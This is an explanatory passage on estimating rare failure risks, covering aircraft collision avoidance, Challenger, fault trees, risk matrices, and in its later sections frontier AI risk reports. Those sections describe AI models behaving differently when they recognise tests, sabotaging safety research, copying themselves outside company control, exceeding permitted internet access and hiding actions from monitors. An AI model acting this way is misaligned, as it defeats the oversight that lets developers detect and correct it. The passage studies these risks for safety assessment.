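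However, 5,000 measurements provide little evidence about whether the normal curve has the right shape that far out. If one error in 10,000 came from a fault that produces errors with three times the usual spread, the failure probability would be about 18 times the estimate. Yet there would be a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 measurements came from the fault.

### Which way the gaps push the result

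Lee and colleagues name several ways in which their stress tests differed from real flight. It is often easier to tell whether each difference makes the estimated risk too high or too low than to tell by how much.

| Simplification | Likely effect on the simulated risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors make no errors | Too low | A wrong altitude or bearing can delay an advisory or point it in the wrong direction |
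| Pilots always comply after a fixed delay | Too low | Some real pilots respond late, wrongly or not at all |
| Early traffic advisories have no effect | Too high | Pilots who know about nearby traffic are less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards it |
| Some starting positions may be unreachable | Too high | The search may count an NMAC that no real flight could lead to |

In one encounter that may have been unreachable, the aircraft started out heading away from each other but turning towards each other. They tightened their turns at 25 seconds and had a near mid-air collision (NMAC) at 40 seconds. Lee and colleagues could not tell how the two aircraft would have got into those positions.

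Espindle and colleagues' simulations of TCAS indicate how much pilot compliance matters. The *risk ratio*, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, was 1.59% when both pilots followed their advisories and 9.61% when only one did. A single unresponsive pilot therefore made the remaining risk six times as high. Nobody has measured the other gaps this way, so there is no basis for assuming that the errors cancel out.

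These simplifications are part of the stress tests. The probabilities for ACAS Xa and TCAS come from separate studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, so the same corrections may not apply to them.

### Specifying a limit instead of estimating the noise

An engineer who cannot estimate the noise reliably can specify an upper limit for it, as in the truck study described earlier, and test the system at that limit. The failure probability is then no higher than the simulated one, provided that the sensor meets its specification.

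The condition is easier to check than the whole system. By the rule of three, about 10.5 million independent measurements without an error beyond five times the specified standard deviation would show, at 95% confidence, that such errors are no more common than the specification allows. At one measurement a second, collecting them would take about four months.

The claim assumes that less noise always means less risk, but small, persistent errors can violate that assumption. The method also trades accuracy for caution. If the specified standard deviation is 10% higher than the real one, the simulated probability of exceeding a five-deviation limit will be about ten times too high. That overestimate may be acceptable for deciding whether a sensor is good enough, but not for predicting how many accidents to expect.

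### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that every calculated probability depends on the calculation being sound. Let $p$ be the reported probability of a catastrophe, $\varepsilon$ the chance that the analysis is flawed, and $q$ the chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then

$$P_{\text{total}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,q$$

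Suppose an analyst reports only $p$, the probability of a catastrophe if the analysis is sound, and puts it at one in a billion. If the analysis has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed, so reducing the reported figure further would hardly change the total.

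The correction matters much less for larger probabilities. If the ACAS Xa analysis had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the true NMAC probability were ten times higher in that case, the overall estimate would rise by only 9%, from 1.74 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.90 × 10⁻⁴.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

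Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Other researchers later found a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The analysts had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody could have been alive to observe its destruction. The corrected estimate was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year.

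*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the analysis had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster if it were wrong was also one in a billion, the combined probability would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times the physicist's limit.

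#### Objections

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than reported. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by much more.

Any analysis might be wrong, but they argue that a second, independent one can still help establish safety, because it reduces the chance that every analysis is wrong. If two independent analyses each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. However, two analyses may share a mistake, as with the software versions that Butler and Finelli discussed.

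Ord and colleagues accept that people can reliably calculate some tiny probabilities, such as the chance of winning a lottery. A lottery is simple by design, and its operators can check the machine over many draws, so an undetected flaw is much less likely than in a simulation of air traffic.

Others worry that the argument would rule out even dropping a pencil, because that might somehow end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related objection, "Pascal's mugging", in which a large enough imagined disaster would justify forbidding almost anything, however improbable the disaster. It replies that this has little bearing on AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

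Ord and colleagues calculate that even if their own argument has a 90% chance of being wrong, the estimate in their example would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

The weakest part of their argument is the estimate of $q$, the chance of disaster if the analysis is flawed, which they admit is very hard to know. A mistake in a safety analysis does not usually make disaster likely. If $q$ were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in their example would be two in a billion, only twice the reported figure. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate needs further support than for producing a more accurate one.

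### The *Challenger* estimates

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

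*Challenger*'s last mission was the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of a loss within 25 flights is 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but only 0.025% if the risk is 1 in 100,000. The accident is therefore evidence for the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, under which a loss within 25 flights was almost 900 times as likely.

Earlier experience supported the same conclusion. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that mature designs might fail 1 time in 50, and that special care might reduce this to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two solid-fuel rockets. NASA officials replied that these figures came from unmanned rockets, and that the success rate of a manned vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

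The accident began at a joint in one of these rockets, sealed by rubber O-rings. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded some of the rings, in one case to a depth of a third of the radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the design had failed, just as a crack a third of the way through a beam would mean that a new bridge's design had failed, even if the bridge was still standing.

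NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion. It assumed that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat, an exponent chosen to fit data on a similar material. Some of the data points lay at twice the fitted curve and others at half of it, so even without other errors, erosion could be twice as deep as predicted. Feynman thought that believing the model's answer was a bigger mistake than anything in the model itself.

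Ord and colleagues' formula shows that the management estimate left out the chance that managers misunderstood the seals. Suppose they had put that chance at 20%, and the risk of disaster on each flight at 5% if they had misunderstood. Their overall estimate would then have been about 1 in 100, the same as the engineers', even if they had kept the risk at 1 in 100,000 if they were right.

Feynman made his own, deliberately rough estimate of the risk from the main engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds, or 500 missions, would bring at least one new surprise, which gives a risk of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Management's figure was again 1 in 100,000. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials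 either, and argues that risk management often has to rely on such imprecise judgements.

### Systems that recognise a test

ACAS X gives the same advisory for the same inputs, whether the aircraft are real or simulated. A language model may notice clues that it is being tested and behave differently, so its test runs may no longer represent how it behaves in use. If it recognises a share $d$ of the tests, the measured failure rate is

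$$P_{\text{test}} = (1-d)\,f + d\,g$$

where $f$ is its failure rate when it does not recognise a test, and $g$ is the rate when it does. Suppose a model fails in 1 in 1,000 ordinary tasks, never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. The measured rate will be 1 in 10,000, however many tests the engineer runs. Similarly, 3,000 tests without a failure would count as only about 300, and would support a failure rate below 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

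AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes an attempt to measure this problem in three Claude models. The researchers built a simulated workplace in which a model acts as a coding assistant inside an AI company. In this simulation, they also reran real tasks from AISI's own use of Anthropic's coding tool. The models could not reliably tell the reruns from the original sessions, so the simulated surroundings contained few clues that they were simulated. When asked, however, the models could still tell alignment tests from ordinary work because of clues in the tasks themselves.

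AISI found no sabotage of safety research by any of the three models. The models could recognise the tests when asked, so this is weaker evidence about their behaviour in real work than the same result from tests they could not recognise. But they may not recognise a test unprompted, or behave differently if they do.

The same difficulty limited what AISI could conclude from the newer models' better behaviour in its replays of the July 2026 attack by Mythos 5. Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. A model that takes more risks when it believes nothing is real could do more harm in tests than in ordinary use, or do harm in ordinary use because it mistakes the real world for a test. Whether tests overstate or understate the risk therefore depends on the model.

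### Checking a simulator against field data

Engineers can't wait for enough collisions to check a simulated collision rate, but they can check the simulator's predictions about more common events, such as advisories, altitude crossings and pilots' responses. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check for disasters in general.

Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, checked the assumption that pilots always comply. They used recordings from US radars that collect the advisories aircraft transmit, and analysed 80,955 encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. A pilot counted as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Only 56% of pilots complied, or 62% after leaving out approaches to parallel runways. When the advisory told a pilot to reverse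 a climb or descent already under way, compliance fell to 29%.

Ignoring an advisory is not always dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an earlier study in which 51% of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet in altitude.

Replacing perfect compliance with the average rate is an improvement, but it can still understate the risk. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of encounter, and that compliance always prevents an NMAC:

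| Kind of encounter | Pilots who comply | Chance of an NMAC if the pilot does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% |
| Difficult | 50% | 5% |

The true NMAC probability is 1.3%. Using the average compliance rate of 70% for both kinds of encounter gives 0.9%, because the average overstates compliance in the encounters where compliance matters most. Londner and Moss found the same effect in simulations of nearly four million encounters. The estimated risk rose when they replaced the average rate with one that depended on the details of each encounter.

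A simulator can match common events and still be wrong about rare ones. In the sensor example, a simulator that left out the occasional fault would match almost all the data but underestimate the failure probability by a factor of 18. Similarly, matching the crash records of driverless fleets does not prove that a simulator is right about the rarest crashes.

Field data can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. TCAS version 7.0 used the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. Espindle and colleagues report that, in European monitoring between 2001 and 2005, an unexpectedly large number of pilots did the opposite, for example by climbing faster. A simulation in which pilots always complied could not have revealed this mistake. Version 7.1 replaced the instruction with "Level off, level off".

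## Sorting failures by severity and likelihood

Once engineers have estimated how often each kind of failure will occur in service, they have to decide which to deal with first. A frequent failure may do little damage and a rare one may kill people, so most ranking schemes combine several ratings:

- *Severity* is how bad the harm would be.
- *Likelihood* is the chance of that harm over a stated period, such as a vehicle's lifetime.
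- *Exposure* is the share of time a system spends in situations where the failure could do harm.
- *Controllability* is the chance that the people involved can still prevent the harm once the failure has begun.

Exposure and controllability both contribute to likelihood. If a malfunction occurs $\lambda$ times per year at random moments, the exposure is $e$ and the controllability is $c$, the yearly rate of harm is

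$$\lambda \times e \times (1-c)$$

Headlamps that go out at noon hurt nobody, and on a dark road the driver may still manage to stop.

### Two ways to rate the same failures

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, combines severity and likelihood in a *risk matrix*. Engineers choose the severity by considering possible deaths and injuries, environmental damage and financial loss, according to AcqNotes' *Element 3*. A presentation published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, sets out the matrix as follows. The percentages and fractions are the usual numerical limits for the words.

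| Chance over an item's lifetime | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A), above 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B), 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C), 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D), 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E), below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

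A catastrophic failure could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. The financial threshold is $1 million for a critical failure and $100,000 for a marginal one.

The automotive standard ISO 26262 rates severity from S0 to S3, exposure from E0 to E4 and controllability from C0 to C3. Together these determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous design and testing. Hazards that fall below A are labelled QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary quality control is enough.

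If none of the three ratings is zero, engineers can add them to find the level. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Addition works because each step represents roughly a factor of ten. E2 means less than 1% of driving time, E3 means 1% to 10%, and E4 means more than 10%. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 means at least 90%, and C3 means fewer than 90%.

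The next table applies both schemes to three invented failures of a truck with a human driver.

| Failure | ISO 26262 ratings | Integrity level | Harm and its chance over the truck's lifetime | MIL-STD-882E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steering turns the truck towards oncoming traffic | S3, E4, C3 | D | Fatal crash, 1 in 2 million | 1E, Medium |
| Both headlamps go out on an unlit road | S3, E2, C2 | A | Fatal crash, 1 in 10,000 | 1D, Serious |
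| A radar fault makes the truck brake for nothing | S1, E4, C1 | QM | Injury that costs the driver a few days' work, 1 in 20 | 3B, Serious |

The steering failure ranks highest under ISO 26262 and lowest under MIL-STD-882E. These rankings are consistent because the integrity level leaves out $\lambda$, the rate of the malfunction. The level specifies how much effort designers should put into keeping that rate low, while the matrix rates the truck as built. The steering failure may be improbable because the designers met level D, so its Medium rating would be a poor reason to relax their precautions.

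Removing the driver from the truck changes the integrity levels even if the hardware stays the same. Nobody on board can then override needless braking. If engineers therefore change the controllability rating for needless braking from C1 to C3, that failure moves from QM to level B.

ISO 26262 covers only harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise when a system is working as designed, such as low sun dazzling a camera. Many failures that stress testing finds fall under ISO 21448.

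### From parts to accidents, and from accidents to parts

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the failure modes of each part of a system and trace their consequences outwards. "Failure mode" here refers more narrowly than before to one way in which one part can fail. For example, if a truck's radar reported an object that was not there, the braking software would detect an obstacle, the truck would brake on an open road, and a car behind might hit it.

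Traditionally, engineers then score each entry from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect in time, and multiply the scores. A potentially fatal failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, so it ranks below a moderate one with three scores of 4, which gets 64. A handbook that American and German carmakers adopted in 2019 replaced the multiplied score with a priority table in which severity counts most.

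FMEA normally considers one fault at a time. The ACAS X encounter in which two aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's response delay involved no faulty part, so it would not appear in an FMEA.

A *fault tree* starts with the accident. Engineers ask what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those events, until they reach events whose probabilities they can estimate. Suppose a truck fails to brake for a stopped car if its brake controller fails, or if its radar and camera both miss the car. For small probabilities,

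$$P_{\text{accident}} \approx P_{\text{controller}} + P_{\text{both sensors}}$$

Suppose the controller fails twice in a million uses and each of the two sensors fails once in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, they fail together once in a million uses. The system's total failure rate is then 3 in a million, and the controller accounts for two thirds of it.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as ice over the front of the truck. With $p$ for the failure probability of one sensor and $\beta$ for the shared proportion,

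$$P_{\text{both sensors}} = \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2 = 0.00005 + 0.00095^2 \approx 51 \times 10^{-6}$$

The total rises to 53 in a million, and the sensors account for 96% of it. Engineers who assumed independence would have worked on the controller first.

Adding a third sensor would barely help if the ice covered that one too, because all three would still fail together about 50 times in a million. If a heater halved the proportion of shared failures, two sensors would fail together about 26 times in a million, so a heater could be a better choice than a third sensor.

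The probabilities of individual part failures are uncertain. WASH-1400, a 1970s American study of reactor safety, described this uncertainty with distributions chosen partly by judgement. *Bayesian Analysis of Component Failure Data* (Shultis, Tillman and colleagues, 1979) showed how to estimate such distributions from failure records, using emergency diesel engines at nuclear plants as an example. Its method allowed for some engines being more reliable than others.

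Such variation makes redundancy less effective even without a shared cause. Suppose that in half of all trucks each sensor fails 2 times in 10,000, and in the other half 18 times. The average failure rate is still one in 1,000, but both sensors fail together 1.64 times in a million instead of once, and nearly all of these joint failures occur in the trucks with the less reliable sensors.

### What stress testing can contribute

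FMEA and fault trees depend on somebody thinking of what could go wrong. A search can find combinations that nobody listed, and engineers can then add them to the tree. Sampling methods can estimate the probability of failure in a given situation, and engineers can combine this with how often the situation arises to estimate how likely the failure is overall.

Simulation also provides evidence on whether harm was avoidable. For example, the truck study separated unavoidable collisions from those the planner could have prevented. This distinction does not directly give a controllability rating, because it was based on whether the truck could have stopped, not whether another driver could have swerved.

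A simulator can calculate the speed at impact, but the severity of injuries also depends on who is in the vehicles and whether they are wearing seat belts. Exposure, or how often a driving situation occurs, has to be estimated from records of real driving. No simulation can determine how many unnecessary braking events are as bad as one death, or how much risk the public should bear.

### How a matrix can rank risks wrongly

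Risk matrices are popular in fields as different as counterterrorism and road building. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions, and showed mathematically that they can rank smaller risks above larger ones.

The "remote" row of the military matrix makes this easy to see, because it spans a factor of 1,000. According to NDIA, a committee chose the limits, and there were too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time, so the scale skips from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The presentation traces the figure of one in a million to the munitions world, where it "seemed unapproachable". Consider two invented hazards that would damage equipment but hurt nobody:

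| Hazard | Loss | Chance over the item's lifetime | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine fire | $20 million | 2 in a million | 1D, Serious | $40 |
| Flooded electronics bay | $5 million | 800 in a million | 2D, Medium | $4,000 |

The flood has 100 times the expected loss but the lower rating.

Cox gives an example in which a risk matrix does worse than choosing at random. Probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard is Low if it is below 0.5 on both scales and Medium if it is above 0.5 on only one. Suppose probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.4 and severity 0.35 is Low, and its risk, the product of the two, is 0.14. One with probability 0.7 and severity 0.05 is Medium, but its risk is only 0.035. Every Low hazard in this example has a higher risk than every Medium one.

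The example is artificial, but severe hazards tend to be rarer than mild ones in a mature system because engineers have worked hardest on them. Ratings are least reliable when the more severe hazards are also the rarer ones.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) introduces Cox's conditions for a risk matrix to agree with a numerical ranking. One modest condition is that every risk in the top category must exceed every risk in the bottom one. The two categories therefore cannot share an edge. Risk rises along a shared edge, so a point in the top category near the edge's lower end would have less risk than a point in the bottom category near its upper end.

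MIL-STD-882E passes this test for financial losses, because every High risk has an expected loss of at least $10,000 and every Low risk has an expected loss below $1,000. The mistakes therefore involve the middle categories, which contain 12 of the 20 cells.

Matrices can also mislead engineers about how much a safety measure helps. Pickering notes in *Risk Matrices* that people use them to show that a measure has reduced the remaining risk. For a potentially fatal failure, lowering the probability from 11 to 9 in 10,000 changes the rating from High to Serious, but lowering it further to 2 in a million, a 450-fold improvement, leaves the rating unchanged.

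The risk rating also depends on how analysts group failures. A potentially fatal failure with a 5 in 1,000 chance over the truck's lifetime is rated High. If analysts divide it into ten equally likely variants, each has a 5 in 10,000 chance and is rated only Serious, though the truck is no safer. Analysts have many chances to do this by accident when a stress test returns thousands of failures.

#### The case for keeping them

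The risk consultant Julian Talbot accepts most of the criticism but still defends matrices. Talbot (2018) argues that they encourage discussion, make priorities more consistent, keep workshops on track and present complicated information concisely. The discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also objects that critics examine poorly defined matrices without considering the information people put into them, and compares this to judging a drug by the laboratory dose that kills half the animals.

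This is a reasonable defence of meetings in which people use a matrix, and Cox's complaint about missing research applies equally to the claim that matrices make decisions worse. But the defence does not solve the problem with the fire and the flood. Even perfectly informed participants would put them in the same two cells, and could rank them correctly only by disregarding the matrix's ranking.

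*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with fully quantitative assessments that use probability distributions. Such assessments are hard to do well for hazards that nobody has measured. But when a stress test has produced an estimated probability, there is little reason to reduce it to the word "remote". Engineers can put the estimate and its uncertainty next to the rating.

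### Accepting the risk that remains

After the repairs, somebody has to decide whether the *residual risk* is acceptable. *MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) lists this as the seventh of eight steps, after verifying that the measures worked and before managing the risk for the rest of the system's life. According to NDIA, the Department of Defense has since March 2007 required an official to accept the risk before people or equipment are exposed to it. A programme manager can accept a Medium risk, but a High one needs the approval of a very senior official, so a wrong rating can also send the decision to the wrong person.

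NDIA notes that the limits in the standard's previous edition applied to individual items, not to a whole fleet. If each of 10,000 trucks has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal crash caused by headlamp failure, the expected number of such crashes across the fleet is one.

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this ALARP (*as low as reasonably practicable*). Under a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable whatever the benefits. It considers a yearly risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

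Between those limits, the test amounts to taking a precaution unless

$$\text{cost} > g \times \text{benefit}$$

where $g$ is greater than 1. Suppose separate wiring for each headlamp would halve the number of fatal failures in the fleet, preventing half a death on average, and that preventing a death is worth £2 million. The benefit is £1 million. At £300 per truck, the wiring costs £3 million.

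Based on a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the company would not install the wiring. It could also leave the wiring out with a $g$ of 2, but would have to install it with a $g$ of 10. The law does not fix a value for $g$, so the decision depends on judgement as well as on the estimated likelihood of failure. If the true failure rate were ten times the estimate, the benefit would be £10 million and the wiring would be worthwhile even with a $g$ of 1.

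### Frontier AI: ratings without frequencies

Developers of the most capable AI models also publish risk ratings, but they mostly have to judge likelihoods instead of measuring them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that the company uses only internally. One part considers eight ways that *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers would reject, could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might sabotage safety research or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

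As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains, Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment and breaks each down into three factors. In symbols,

$$R = \sum_k p_k\, h_k\, u_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $k$ occurs, $h_k$ is the harm to expect if it does, and $u_k$ is the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an accounting identity, which is true but useful only if someone can measure the factors. Severity and likelihood appear here as they do in a risk matrix, and $u_k$ resembles the part of ISO 26262 that concerns controllability.

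Anthropic states its main conclusions in words:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, affecting many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, limited to particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Readers can interpret words like these very differently. If two readers could reasonably assume values that differ fivefold for each of three factors, the products of those values could differ 125-fold.

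The conclusions also share a possible cause of error. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight. Mowshowitz points out that, according to the report, many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. If two claims each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong. That chance rises to about 5% if undetected covert capabilities account for half of each claim's 10%. As with the iced-over sensors, adding more claims that depend on the same assumption would hardly reduce the risk.

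#### METR's review

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give their assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to align the models.

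A low rating based on a model's limited capabilities may not last, so it needs to be justified again for each more capable model. Similarly, a truck that is safe because it cannot exceed walking pace becomes dangerous when someone fits a bigger engine, unless its brakes are good enough.

Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The $u_k$ term in the formula may therefore be larger than a reader of the public report would think.

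Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change any conclusions.

Other evidence supports the doubts about monitoring. Mowshowitz notes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one of Anthropic's evaluations, and that the company discovered this only in a large retrospective review. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, mentions an eleven-month classifier gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

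Mowshowitz also doubts that listing eight routes to catastrophe and arguing against each one shows the overall risk is low. An FMEA has the same weakness, because it can omit the failure that eventually happens even when every entry is filled in.

#### What a change of rating means

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. The August 2026 rating was "low". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims taken together would still imply "very low", but the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. The rating therefore combines the size of the risk with uncertainty about it, so a reader cannot tell from the rating alone which of them changed.

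METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on another part of the report, about AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Although METR had much more access for this review, including extensive internal data, the answer was still a matter of judgement.

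Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outsiders cannot yet properly verify such ratings. Cotra says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies and independent investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

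The rate at which monitors miss misbehaviour is one of the easier factors to estimate, because testers can plant examples and count how many go unnoticed. If monitors caught 95 of 100 planted cases, the miss rate for cases of that kind would probably be between 2% and 11%. A model that was deliberately hiding its actions might escape notice more often than the planted examples did.
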